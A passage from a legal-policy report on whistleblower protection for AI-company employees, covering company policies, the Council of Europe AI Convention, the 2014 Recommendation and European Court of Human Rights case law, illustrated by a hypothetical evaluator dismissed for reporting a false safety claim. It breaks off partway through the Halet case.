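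Neither organisation could measure whether the policies work. AIWI distinguishes between companies that publish only a policy and those that also publish results, such as the number of reports, how satisfied the people who made them were, and what share of those people later left. No major AI company regularly publishes such results. Every company scored 0 for tracking them in both the institute's 2026 index and its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

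Some evidence suggests that staff do not trust official channels. One respondent to an anonymous survey, quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A few quotations cannot show how common this fear is, but regularly published survey results could.

### What a promise is worth when the company breaks it

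In the United States, a company's promise not to retaliate may give a worker no legal claim of its own. Most employment is "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, and technology companies usually restate this in their contracts. According to AIWI, an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not cancel them. AIWI found no such binding language in OpenAI's policy. A dismissed employee would therefore need a statute that protects her report.

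The wording of a policy also leaves the company room to deny that it broke its promise. OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or reducing her responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The company initially decides whether a poor review was retaliation or falls under that exclusion.

A contract can have much more force than a policy, as Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams shows. Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta argued that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 10 for listing forbidden forms of retaliation,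 but 0 for making exceptions to non-disparagement agreements.

The institute's reviewers concluded that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. Some of the evidence for this is weak, including complaints that the companies dispute. A British tribunal dismissed one of these complaints, in which Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee, claimed she faced retaliation for reporting a manager. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, months before OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it fired became public.

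A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those commitments were not about what employees may say, but no outside body could enforce them either.

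Reporting internally can be risky because the employer often learns whom to retaliate against. AIWI cites research that people who reported internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure overstates the danger, because most whistleblowers go to their employer first and would make up most of the cases even if every route were equally dangerous. AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern.

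Policies have some value. They tell staff where to report concerns, allow the company to discipline a manager who retaliates, and give journalists and legislators a standard to hold the company to. A published policy is more useful as a standard than a private one, because outsiders can see when the company has broken it.

If the evaluator's employer had a policy like OpenAI's, she would have used it properly by reporting to her manager. The manager should have passed the report on, and dismissing her for it would have broken the company's promise. She could complain to the compliance team, but that team works for the company that dismissed her, and she would need a law to get her job back against the company's wishes. If she worked for a contractor instead, even the promise might not help. The policy covers people who provide services to the developer, but the contractor dismissed her and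 had promised her nothing.

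## What does the Council of Europe's AI treaty say about whistleblowers?

The Council of Europe's AI Convention, the first international treaty on AI, doesn't oblige countries to pass the kind of whistleblower law that the evaluator needs. None of its 36 articles mentions whistleblowers. The explanatory report published with it suggests protecting them but leaves the choice to each government. That suggestion fits the evaluator's situation unusually well.

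### Article 8 and the drafters' commentary

The suggestion appears in the commentary on Article 8. The article itself requires each state that joins the treaty to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" for work on AI systems, from design to retirement (Council of Europe, 2024). These requirements must suit the context and the risks, and they extend to identifying AI-generated content. Governments can choose their own methods of oversight.

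According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), transparency can include keeping records of how a company tested a system and what it did to reduce the risks. Oversight means monitoring, evaluating and guiding work on AI. The report lists many ways to do this, including audits, certification, regulators and human rights bodies. Paragraph 64 adds whistleblower protection as another possibility.

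The drafters therefore present whistleblower protection as a way to oversee AI, not as a workers' right. A government can replace one method of oversight with another, so it could require audits, give whistleblowers no protection and still comply with Article 8.

### What paragraph 64 covers

The first sentence of paragraph 64 says that "one option, in some cases, could be" to protect whistleblowers. A government may therefore decline to protect them, or protect only people who work on certain kinds of system.

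The drafters propose "some form of protection from retaliation", which sets no minimum. They leave open who has the burden of proof, whether a court can suspend a dismissal, and whether the worker gets compensation. They also don't mention confidentiality, or immunity for someone who reveals a trade secret in her report.

The phrase "internal whistleblowers" could mean people who work inside an organisation or people who report inside it. Under the second meaning, the evaluator would be covered when she told her manager but not if she went to an authority. The drafters more likely meant the first, because their second sentence refers governments to the 2014 Recommendation, which also deals with reports to authorities and the public.

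Even then, it is unclear who counts as an insider. A contractor's employee may know as much about a model as the developer's own staff but works for a different company. Former employees, some of whom signed the Right to Warn letter, have inside knowledge but have left the developer. A government could include both groups or neither without contradicting the paragraph.

The wording also does not specify who should receive the report. A law could protect disclosures to newspapers, to an outside safety group such as METR, or only to a manager, and still fit the wording.

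The drafters name two subjects for a whistleblower's report but don't define the first, "misconduct". The Icelandic politician Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir (2024) wrote in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, that whistleblowers may report "misconduct and breaches of law". Her wording suggests that misconduct can be lawful. If so, the term could cover a company releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy.

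It fits less well when something is dangerous but nobody has behaved badly. If a developer tests a model properly, publishes the worrying results and lawfully releases it anyway, an engineer who thinks the release is reckless may find it hard to call it misconduct. The 2014 Recommendation's test of a threat or harm to the public interest would fit her concern better.

The other subject is "the veracity of public statements", by which the drafters presumably meant reports about whether a statement is true. On that reading, an employee could report that the company had told the public something untrue about its system without having to show that the statement broke any law or cost investors money.

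But the word "public" narrows this. If a company lies privately to a regulator or an outside tester, an employee would have to report the lie as misconduct. A company that runs a weapons test and publishes nothing has made no public statement that could be false. Protection for reports of false statements is therefore most useful where companies must publish safety information or choose to.

The statements must come from "artificial intelligence actors", another term that the treaty does not define. The term clearly includes developers, and probably also companies and public bodies that use AI systems.

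The evaluator fits almost every phrase of the suggestion. She is an employee, and her company dismissed her after she reported a false public statement. A government that adopted the suggestion as written would protect her, but it could decide how strongly. It could leave her out if she worked for a contractor.

### What the treaty requires of governments

A government does not break the treaty by ignoring paragraph 64 of the explanatory report, because the report is not authoritative. Judges and officials may still use the report to understand an unclear article, but they could not easily use it to turn a general duty of oversight into a specific duty to protect whistleblowers, especially since the drafters called that protection an option.

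Article 8 is also easy to satisfy. States must "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe explains that existing laws can be enough. Guidance and other non-binding measures may count too. A country could point to its general whistleblower law or, if it has none, to its AI regulator. States may offer more protection than the treaty requires.

A dismissed employee could not sue her employer for breaking the treaty, because it binds states, not employers. If two states disagree about what the treaty means, they must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

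Each state must also have at least one independent body to oversee compliance. Such a body would be a natural place to report a false safety claim, but the treaty does not require it to accept reports from insiders. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, wanted these bodies to have explicit powers to investigate and to act on complaints. The final text gives them only "the necessary powers, expertise and resources".

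Paragraph 64 could gain influence through the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of states that have joined the treaty. The conference may recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, so it could recommend protecting AI whistleblowers under Article 8. According to a draft of the explanatory report quoted by Ævarsdóttir, such recommendations would not bind states, but states should take them into account in good faith. Adding a binding article would be much harder, since every state that had joined would have to accept the amendment.

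### Private companies

The treaty's main weakness for AI employees is that it doesn't require states to apply its principles and obligations to all private companies. States must apply the treaty to AI work by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change that declaration at any time.

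A state that chooses other measures does not have to apply Article 8 to private developers. According to the explanatory report, it may not need new legislation and can use voluntary measures. It could therefore rely partly on company promises, such as those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's whistleblowing policies.

A developer can fall under different rules for different work. The state must apply the treaty in full to work the developer does for a government agency, such as running a public service with AI, but the state's declaration determines what applies when the developer sells a chatbot to the public. If two evaluators at the same company report similar false statements about different projects, the treaty may require oversight of only one of those projects.

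The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called this arrangement "a significant loophole" in its opinion on the draft, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). It urged all member states to apply the principles in full to private companies. A network of national human rights institutions that observed the negotiations made a similar criticism.

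The arrangement was a compromise to get more states to join. According to Ævarsdóttir, some of the negotiating states would not accept equal treatment of public and private bodies. A stricter treaty would have done little for employees in a country that refused to join it. Ævarsdóttir disliked the compromise but thought it unrealistic to reopen the talks, and she took some comfort in the fact that every state must report on what it does about private companies.

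A federal country such as the United States may also limit its obligations so that the treaty binds its central government but does not require its states to pass laws. In areas the states control, the central government would only have to tell them about the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act.

### Security, research and trade secrets

A state need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The drafters explain that it does cover ordinary police work, and that if a system has both security and other uses, it still covers the other uses.

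The security exemption should not cover the evaluator's work, because the company sells the model to the public. But if she ran the test with an intelligence agency, the government could argue that this work protected national security, which would make her case under the treaty weakest for her most alarming findings.

The exemption does not remove her other rights. States must still respect international human rights law in their security work, including the European Convention on Human Rights where it applies. Ævarsdóttir still objected to a blanket exemption, and the Assembly proposed allowing states to restrict the treaty on security grounds only where necessary.

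The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet "made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption could cover pre-release tests like the evaluator's. It would matter less once the company released the model, because the drafters expect released systems, in principle, to comply with the treaty, including in their design and development.

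The exemption would matter more if the company kept the model for its own staff. A developer may use a new model internally for months, and the treaty doesn't make clear whether internal use counts as making the model available for use. Some tests could fall outside the exemption because they affect other people. The test that led to the Hugging Face breach might be an example, if it had exposed personal data.

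Trade secrets are a separate difficulty. Paragraph 62 of the explanatory report acknowledges that transparency may conflict with confidentiality, privacy and national security, and says that states "are required to strike a proper balance". This wording is much firmer than "one option, in some cases", and an employer could cite it to argue that staff should keep test results secret.

The argument would be weak against the evaluator. Paragraph 62 is about what governments should make AI companies disclose, and the drafters add that the balance must not alter human rights law.

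### How whistleblowers dropped out of the treaty

The idea of a binding rule goes back at least to 2021. That December, a Council of Europe expert committee on AI finished its proposals for a treaty, and Ævarsdóttir writes that it recommended a specific provision on whistleblowers. The committee also proposed, in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), that the treaty apply to both public and private bodies.

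The early drafts did not take up the recommendation. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), which the chair of the negotiations prepared that January, covered private companies but had no clause on whistleblowers. In July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still had no such clause in its chapter on implementation, where later versions included one.

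By 18 December 2023, negotiators had added a whistleblower provision. Article 19 of the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) would have required each state to take "appropriate measures to ensure protection of whistleblowers". The article covered AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. All of it was in square brackets, which meant negotiators had not agreed on the text.

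The December article was stronger than paragraph 64 because it would have created a duty. It was also broader, because it was not limited to "internal" whistleblowers and did not require misconduct. An engineer who reported a serious danger to human rights could have qualified for protection even if her company had followed every rule. But the article did not mention false public statements, and the phrase "appropriate measures" would still have let governments decide what protection to provide.

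The article was gone by the time the negotiators finished in March 2024, and only the passage in the explanatory report remained. Ævarsdóttir does not give a reason, but she writes that a drafting group open only to potential parties settled some of the final compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, too late for the full committee to analyse them properly. It is unknown whether the article was part of a bargain over scope.

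On 18 April 2024, the Assembly asked for the whistleblower article to be restored, with almost the same wording as in the December draft. Ævarsdóttir had argued that whistleblowers could help put several of the treaty's principles into practice, including transparency, accountability and reliability. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the treaty on 17 May without the article. Article 19 now deals with public consultation.

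### Status in 2026

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it or otherwise agreed to be bound. Three months must then pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month.

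In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a decision to conclude the treaty, a step towards the EU joining it. The treaty's text is attached in the Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The treaty was still not in force on 24 June 2026, when the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), also known as Resolution 2662, urged states to sign and ratify it "in order to allow its rapid entry into force". Even if the missing ratifications had arrived that week, the treaty could not have taken effect before October 2026.

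In Resolution 2662, the Assembly also asked governments, among other things, to hold AI developers accountable for any harm their services cause, to strengthen transparency, and to consider a moratorium on developing AI that surpasses human abilities. It did not ask them to protect whistleblowers. An employee who reports a failed test may help prevent harm, whereas accountability usually begins after someone has been hurt.

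The omission does not show that the Assembly had changed its mind since 2024. The resolution was about democracy and came from its political affairs committee, while the earlier request had come from its legal affairs committee.

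## How does the Council of Europe's 2014 Recommendation apply to AI developers?

The 2014 Recommendation doesn't mention AI, but its principles are meant for every public and private employer, which includes AI developers. It also supplies much of the detail missing from paragraph 64 of the AI Convention's explanatory report.

An employee cannot sue under the Recommendation, because it only asks governments to set up a "framework" of rules that protect whistleblowers, bodies that receive their reports, and courts that can give them a remedy. A government may spread the rules over several laws or leave some of them to collective agreements between employers and unions. It may also modify the 29 principles to suit its legal system, according to the explanatory memorandum published with the text. A state could therefore say it follows the Recommendation while leaving out the parts that AI employees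 need most.

### Which AI workers count

Under Principle 3, states should protect everyone who works in the public or private sector, paid or unpaid, whatever kind of contract they have. For an AI developer, that would include engineers, interns, volunteers who test models before release, and workers at outsourcing firms who label training data. Principle 4 adds former staff, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticised OpenAI after leaving. States may also include job applicants who learn of a danger during recruitment.

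The memorandum uses more cautious wording about contractors, saying that states "might also wish" to protect consultants, freelancers and subcontractors. A government that wanted to exclude outside testers could quote that sentence. But the principle carries more weight, because the Committee of Ministers adopted the Recommendation and only took note of the memorandum, according to the Council of Europe's *How to protect whistleblowers?*.

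Workers with different contracts may get different remedies. A court can reinstate an employed engineer who was fired, but a volunteer has no job to be reinstated to, and retaliation against her is more likely to be a bad reference or an end to the work.

Principle 6 leaves professional privilege intact. If executives told a company lawyer in confidence that a safety report was false, whistleblower law generally would not protect her or her assistant for revealing it. A developer might therefore be tempted to run its most sensitive tests through its lawyers. That probably wouldn't stop the people who ran the tests from reporting the results, since they would know them from their own work.

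### Is a lawful but dangerous model a threat to the public interest?

The Recommendation covers AI employees who report a danger to people's health or safety or to the environment. It applies to reports of "acts and omissions that represent a threat or harm to the public interest". Each state defines the public interest for itself, but under Principle 2 the definition should at least include violations of law and human rights, and risks to public health, public safety and the environment.

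The Recommendation's minimum lists risks to public safety separately from violations, so a risk can count even if nobody has broken a law. The drafters also expected whistleblowers to notice things going wrong early, "whether it involves deliberate wrongdoing or not". A model that helps users build a biological weapon is a risk to public safety. A law that met the minimum would protect an engineer who reported that risk, even in a country with no rules on AI.

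The threat must come from something the company did or failed to do. Releasing the model would be an act, and failing to secure it against theft would be an omission, so reports should rarely fail this condition.

Other AI risks fall outside the minimum. An engineer who believes that a model will put huge numbers of people out of work, or help its owner gain political power, may struggle to identify a danger to health or safety, or a human rights violation by the company. A state could include such harms in its definition of the public interest, but it doesn't have to.

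The Recommendation also sets no threshold for how large or likely a risk must be. This makes it more generous to whistleblowers than California's SB 53, which protects safety disclosures only when the risk reaches a "catastrophic" level. But courts would have to decide when a small chance of an enormous harm becomes a risk to public safety. Principle 2 partly addresses this problem. Under it, states should define the scope of their laws clearly enough for an ordinary person to tell what they cover, so a statute that merely repeated the words "public interest" would be inadequate.

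### Does the Recommendation cover a false claim that breaks no law?

A false public claim probably counts under Principle 2 if it hides a danger, although the principle's minimum does not list false public claims. The memorandum lists subjects on which a law would typically protect a report, including crime, breaches of regulations and risks to public health, and the list ends with "a cover-up of any of the above". A company that announces that its model passed a weapons test it actually failed is concealing a risk to public safety.

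Protection is much less certain when the false claim hides nothing dangerous. For example, a developer might exaggerate how well its model writes code. If that misled customers, the company may have broken consumer law, and an employee could report the violation. If it broke no law, her protection would depend on how her country defines the public interest. The drafters wrote in their introduction that information about how private companies do business is important for consumer protection and fair competition. This supports a broad definition, but it does not add anything to the minimum definition.

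The case is harder when a company claims to have run a safety test that it skipped. Nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, so there may be no known risk to cover up. The employee's best argument is that releasing the model without the test is an omission that threatens the public. A court might accept this argument for a test for weapons-related risks and reject it for a minor test. A government could avoid the dispute by adding "the veracity of public statements", a phrase from paragraph 64, to its list of protected subjects.

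### National security

Principle 5 allows special rules for information about national security, defence, intelligence, public order and international relations. These rules could affect AI employees because a government might want to keep some test results secret, such as those on biological weapons or hacking.

According to the drafters, a state may give whistleblowers weaker rights in these areas but may not leave them "completely without protection or a potential defence". The rules must also depend on the type of information, not on who holds it, so a state could not exclude everyone at a developer with a military contract from the ordinary rules. An evaluator there might be covered by the special rules if she reported a classified test, but by the ordinary rules if she reported that a chatbot was dangerous for children.

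The memorandum summarises one possible approach, the Tshwane Principles, which 22 organisations and academic centres drafted and published in 2013. They would protect public servants, including contractors for intelligence agencies, who disclose information to the public on four conditions:

- The information concerns wrongdoing by the government or its contractors.
- The person first tried to report it, unless that would have been useless or dangerous.
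- She revealed no more than was reasonably necessary.
- She reasonably believed that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the harm.

Someone who reports a dangerous model might not meet the first condition if the contractor that built it did nothing wrong. Under the Tshwane Principles, the state should still not punish a person who does not meet one of the conditions if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy.

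### Where employees may report

Principle 14 lists three channels: the employer, public authorities such as regulators and the police, and the public. The Recommendation does not rank them. Principle 17 encourages reporting to the employer or the authorities, but the drafters explain that this should not reduce anyone's protection. The EU's directive is stricter, because it protects public disclosure only in certain circumstances.

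However, under Principle 24, if a worker goes straight to the public without using her employer's internal reporting system, a court may take that into account when it decides how much protection or compensation to give her. OpenAI has such a system, so an engineer there who went first to a newspaper might receive less. The company still could not use her choice as an excuse to dismiss her. The principle doesn't apply to someone who skips the internal system and goes to a regulator.

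The drafters count "public interest groups" among the usual recipients of public disclosures. An AI researcher who took a concern to a safety nonprofit such as METR would therefore be making a public disclosure, even if METR published nothing. That is better for her than California law, which, as Charlie Bullock reads it, does not protect such reports. But the drafters rule out any right to reveal confidential information unrelated to the suspected threat.

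External reporting may be the hardest channel to provide for AI. A country without an AI regulator might send an engineer to the police or a data protection authority, which may not be able to judge the result of a weapons test. Under Principle 9, states should have effective ways of acting on reports. The drafters add that regulators need suitable powers and resources, which for AI would mean hiring people who understand the tests.

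### Contracts and lawsuits

Principle 11 would prevent an employer from using a contract to stop or punish a public interest report. According to the drafters, this includes settlement agreements, and "no one can contract out of the right" to report. Under this principle, OpenAI's old exit agreements could not have stopped a former employee from warning the public about a dangerous model. The company also could not have required staff to get its consent before going to the authorities, which the complaint to the SEC alleged it did. A developer could still enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who sold its designs to a competitor.

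If the company sues anyway, Principle 23 entitles the whistleblower to raise her report in her defence. The Council of Europe (2022) noted in an evaluation that this does not necessarily give her the kind of immunity provided by the EU's directive. She might still have to pay for a lawyer and wait for a judgment, even if she wins the case.

Principle 10 preserves the ordinary legal rights of people harmed by inaccurate reports. It is meant to cover only human beings, so a manager wrongly accused of falsifying a test could rely on it, but an AI company could not.

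### Confidentiality and investigation

Principle 18 entitles whistleblowers to confidentiality, subject to the right to a fair trial. The drafters allow an authority to share a report with another agency when it needs to, with proper safeguards. If prosecutors charged an executive over a false safety report and the evaluator who blew the whistle had essential evidence, a judge might have to decide whether to reveal her name.

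Principle 19 requires employers and authorities to investigate reports promptly and to act on the results where necessary. How quickly they must investigate depends on the available resources and the scale of the harm. If a developer plans to release a model next week, a three-month investigation could come too late to prevent harm. Principle 20 adds that someone who reports internally should normally hear what the company did about the report.

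These duties may affect whether people report at all. The drafters cite American surveys in which federal employees said they stayed silent mainly because they didn't think anyone would fix the problem, with fear of retaliation second. They also suggest that courts could award damages to a whistleblower whose employer failed to investigate properly. An AI employee could then have a claim against a company that ignored her warning, even if it never punished her.

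### Mistakes, retaliation and proof

Principle 22 protects a worker who misjudged what her information meant, or who warned of a threat that never materialised, if she had reasonable grounds for her report. Test results for AI models are often ambiguous. An evaluator who reported that a model had given instructions for a weapon that looked convincing to her would keep her protection even if a specialist later found that the instructions would not work.

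Principle 21 forbids retaliation "of any form". Its examples include dismissal, demotion and cuts to wages. Cancelling an employee's equity isn't listed but would surely count. The drafters also wanted the ban to cover threats and passive forms of retaliation, such as refusing to promote or train someone. But the principle applies only to the employer and people acting on its behalf, so if another AI developer refused to hire a whistleblower because of her report, she would probably have no protection.

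The principles and the memorandum differ on how much the worker must prove. Under Principle 25, she must provide reasonable grounds to believe that the employer was retaliating, and the employer must then establish that it was not. According to the memorandum, she only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The employer must then prove that its action was "fair and not linked in any way to the whistleblowing".

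The memorandum's version would help an AI employee whose employer gave a plausible reason for dismissing her, such as careless handling of secrets. Even if that reason was genuine, the employer would lose if it also wanted to punish her. Under the American law in *Murray v. UBS*, the employer could win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Principle 26 calls for interim relief, especially for people who have lost their jobs. This could be valuable at an AI company, where a dismissed employee may stop earning equity. If a court suspended her dismissal, her shares might continue to vest during the case. The Recommendation doesn't specify final remedies, though its drafters thought they should be as full as possible.

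### How far states have followed it

In March 2021, the committee that had drafted the Recommendation sent a questionnaire to the Council of Europe's member states. Only 23 replied, slightly under half. According to the Council of Europe's evaluation of the answers, all 23 reported some protection, but seven had no dedicated whistleblower law: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Monaco, Poland and Russia, which was then a member. Eighteen said the Recommendation had been at least adequate in helping them review their systems.

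These governments were assessing themselves, and some were lenient. Russia was among seven that reported no challenges in implementing the Recommendation, although it also said it did not officially recognise the concept of a whistleblower. The Recommendation's influence is also difficult to separate from that of the EU's directive. Most of the governments that replied were EU members, and four of the seven governments without a dedicated law were preparing one because the directive required it.

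Many governments had built their protections around corruption or criminal justice. This is the most worrying finding for AI employees, because such a law may help an official who reports a bribe but not an engineer who reports a dangerous model. No government described in any detail how it protected people who went public. Only Ireland had clearly set up a special scheme for security information, in which a serving or retired judge receives the disclosures.

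Serbia was a more encouraging example. Its judges must have special training before they hear whistleblower cases, and its authorities considered interim relief one of their most successful protections.

The evaluation also identified a weakness in the Recommendation itself, which has no principle on penalties for employers that mistreat whistleblowers. It suggested considering an update with new principles on penalties, training for judges and free legal advice. It also suggested a duty on employers to prevent harm to whistleblowers, like the one Australia introduced in 2019. An AI developer with such a duty would have to protect an evaluator from a hostile manager, not just compensate her afterwards.

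### What the Parliamentary Assembly asked for

In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly invited member states to review their whistleblower laws and asked the Committee of Ministers to draw up guidelines. The Committee responded with the 2014 Recommendation. In 2015, the Assembly asked for a binding treaty, which the Committee declined to prepare.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe repeated the request in October 2019 and adopted a list of proposed reforms, Resolution 2300, *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers all over Europe* (2019). The resolution passed with 128 votes in favour and 18 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *PACE wants to go further than EU directive in protection of whistleblowers*.

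The Committee of Ministers again refused to prepare a treaty. It argued in its reply, the Council of Europe's *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers all over Europe* (2020), that countries protected whistleblowers so differently that negotiations would take a long time and might fail. It preferred to encourage governments to follow the existing recommendations. The evaluation two years later showed that they had done so unevenly.

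Several of the reforms in Resolution 2300 would help AI employees. The Assembly wanted to protect organisations as well as individuals, so a group such as METR could qualify as a whistleblower. It also wanted to protect whistleblowers from retaliation by third parties, which could apply when a developer puts pressure on a contractor. People who work in national security would have a public interest defence if the state prosecuted them for revealing secrets.

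Each country would also have an independent authority to investigate retaliation and, where necessary, reinstate whistleblowers. Fines on those who broke whistleblower laws would help pay for whistleblowers' lawyers. The authority could also tell a whistleblower early on whether she appeared to meet the law's conditions, although only a court could make the final decision. That could be especially useful to an engineer who was unsure whether the law covered reports about a lawful but dangerous model.

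The resolution was less protective than the Recommendation in one respect. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe defined a whistleblower as someone who reports "in good faith", a condition the Recommendation deliberately omitted. The Assembly softened this condition by proposing that courts presume good faith and by warning against requiring purely altruistic motives.

The Assembly has since returned to the subject. In an August 2024 introductory memorandum, *Ensuring better protection of whistleblowers in Europe*, the Finnish politician Anna-Kristiina Mikkonen (2024) called the remaining gaps in national protection "very significant" and proposed a full report that would identify countries in need of reform. Her memorandum does not discuss AI. Notes from a Council of Europe committee meeting suggest that the Assembly was still working on the report in November 2025.

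### The evaluator's case

A law that fully followed the Recommendation would protect the evaluator from the moment she told her manager, even if she had not yet contacted an authority, because telling a manager counts as a report. The drafters wanted protection for internal reports to be "as close to automatic as possible". She learned of the failed test through her work, and it revealed a risk to public safety that the company concealed in its published report. She would not have to show that the company broke a law.

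The company should have investigated her concern and told her what it had done. Once she challenged her dismissal, the company would have to prove that it had not dismissed her because of the report. Her case would be strong even under the stricter wording of Principle 25, since her manager knew what she had reported before the dismissal. A court could suspend the dismissal while it considered the case. If specialists later decided the model's answers were harmless, she would still have protection, because a failed test gave her reasonable grounds for her report.

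She could also go to an authority or the press after losing her job, whatever her contract said. Because she had already reported internally, she would not risk the reduced protection that Principle 24 allows. She should still withhold the model's actual answers, because the public would not need them to understand the warning. The Recommendation does not settle how much compensation she would receive, or whether the company would pay a penalty.

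If she worked for a contractor, the law would protect her from the contractor but probably not from the developer. The contractor could not lawfully dismiss her for her report, even to please the developer. But the developer could cancel the testing contract, and the contractor might then dismiss her whole team for lack of work. She would struggle to prove that the contractor had retaliated, and Principle 21 would give her no claim against the developer.

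## What does the European Court of Human Rights protect?

A punished whistleblower cannot sue under the 2014 Recommendation, but she may have a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds every Council of Europe state. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and since 2008 the European Court of Human Rights has used it to protect some employees who reveal confidential information from work. The claim is against the state whose courts failed to protect her, not against the company that dismissed her.

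### How Article 10 reaches a private employer

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to share information "without interference by public authority", as quoted in the Court's case-law factsheet *Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information* (2024). States may restrict this right where "necessary in a democratic society", for example to protect public safety, a reputation or information received in confidence.

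Article 10 binds public authorities, so a private AI developer does not breach it by dismissing someone. But the court has held that states must sometimes protect speech from private interference. A dismissed employee first challenges her employer in the national courts. If those courts uphold the dismissal without properly weighing her freedom of expression, the state has failed in its duty, and she can bring a case against the state in Strasbourg.

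The Court's judgment in *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024) shows how this works, on facts similar to the evaluator's. Ishkhan Aghajanyan was a senior researcher at an Armenian chemical factory that was 90 per cent owned by a private company. Between 2006 and 2010 he repeatedly warned managers that the factory was mishandling chemical waste. In April 2010 a newspaper published an interview in which he criticised the management, gave salary figures and warned about the waste. According to the article, 1,000 tons of it could ignite at any moment. The factory dismissed him the next month. His contract forbade him to publish commercial secrets, and the factory's rules defined these broadly enough to include its experiments and how it stored raw material.

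The Armenian courts upheld the dismissal, mainly citing the factory's own rules. The European Court unanimously found a violation. The national courts had not examined his earlier warnings, his motives, the public interest in the danger, the harm to the factory, or whether a milder punishment would have been enough. They had also ignored a contradiction, since the factory called his statements false in its dismissal order while the courts treated them as secrets.

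So an AI developer could not win a case in Europe just by pointing to a contract that makes every test result a trade secret. But the Court faulted the national judges' reasoning, and they might have upheld the same dismissal without breaching Article 10 if they had weighed all these points. The Court also did not decide whether Aghajanyan was a whistleblower. The Spanish labour lawyer Miñarro Yanini (2025), in *Protection of employees reporting on environmental risks arising from industrial activities*, called the general right to free expression a solution for such workers, "but not the appropriate one".

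### The six criteria

The court's test for whistleblowers comes from the case of Iacob Guja, who headed the press department of the Moldovan Prosecutor General's Office. He leaked two documents to the press that revealed a senior politician's interference in criminal proceedings, and the office dismissed him. In 2008 the Grand Chamber, the 17-judge panel for the court's most important cases, unanimously found that Moldova had violated Article 10, and awarded him €10,000 in damages and €8,413 in costs, according to the court's press release *Grand Chamber judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

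The judges set out six criteria for deciding whether a state may allow the punishment of someone who discloses confidential information from work:

- **Available channels:** could the employee have gone to a superior or an authority instead of the public?
- **Public interest:** how strong is the public's interest in the information?
- **Authenticity:** is the information accurate, and did the employee check it as far as she could?
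- **Harm to the employer:** how much damage did the disclosure do?
- **Good faith:** did the employee act for the public's benefit, or out of a grudge or for money?
- **Severity of the sanction:** how harsh was the punishment, and would it frighten others into silence?

The court considers them in no fixed order and then weighs them together.

In Heinisch v. Germany (2011), most of the factors the Court weighs favoured the employee. A geriatric nurse had filed a criminal complaint about poor care caused by understaffing at a state-owned company. The company dismissed her without notice, and the German courts refused to reinstate her. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the public interest in the care of vulnerable people outweighed the company's reputation. It was also concerned that her dismissal could deter other nurses from reporting such problems, which they would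 be the first to notice and against which patients often could not defend themselves.

A whistleblower can lose a case just by failing to check the facts. Lothar Gawlik was deputy chief physician at Liechtenstein's only public hospital. In September 2014 he read in the electronic records that four patients had died after receiving morphine, and he concluded that his superior had practised euthanasia. He told the chair of a parliamentary committee, then filed a criminal complaint, and later reported six more deaths. He knew that the hospital's paper files were more complete, and he could have consulted them. They showed that all ten patients had been receiving end-of-life care. Two outside experts cleared his superior, and the hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice.

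In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Gawlik had acted in good faith but found no violation. It held that the public interest in unverified information did not outweigh the harm to the hospital and the accused doctor. The decision was unanimous, according to ROL Platform's *Justified dismissal of a whistleblower*. Liechtenstein's constitutional court had called Gawlik's suspicions understandable based on the electronic records alone, so a law that required only reasonable belief might have protected him.

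### What Halet changed

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC. In 2012 he gave a journalist fourteen tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters, which later became part of the "Luxleaks" revelations about corporate tax avoidance. The tax arrangements were legal. PwC dismissed him, and the Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000 for offences that included theft and breach of professional secrecy.

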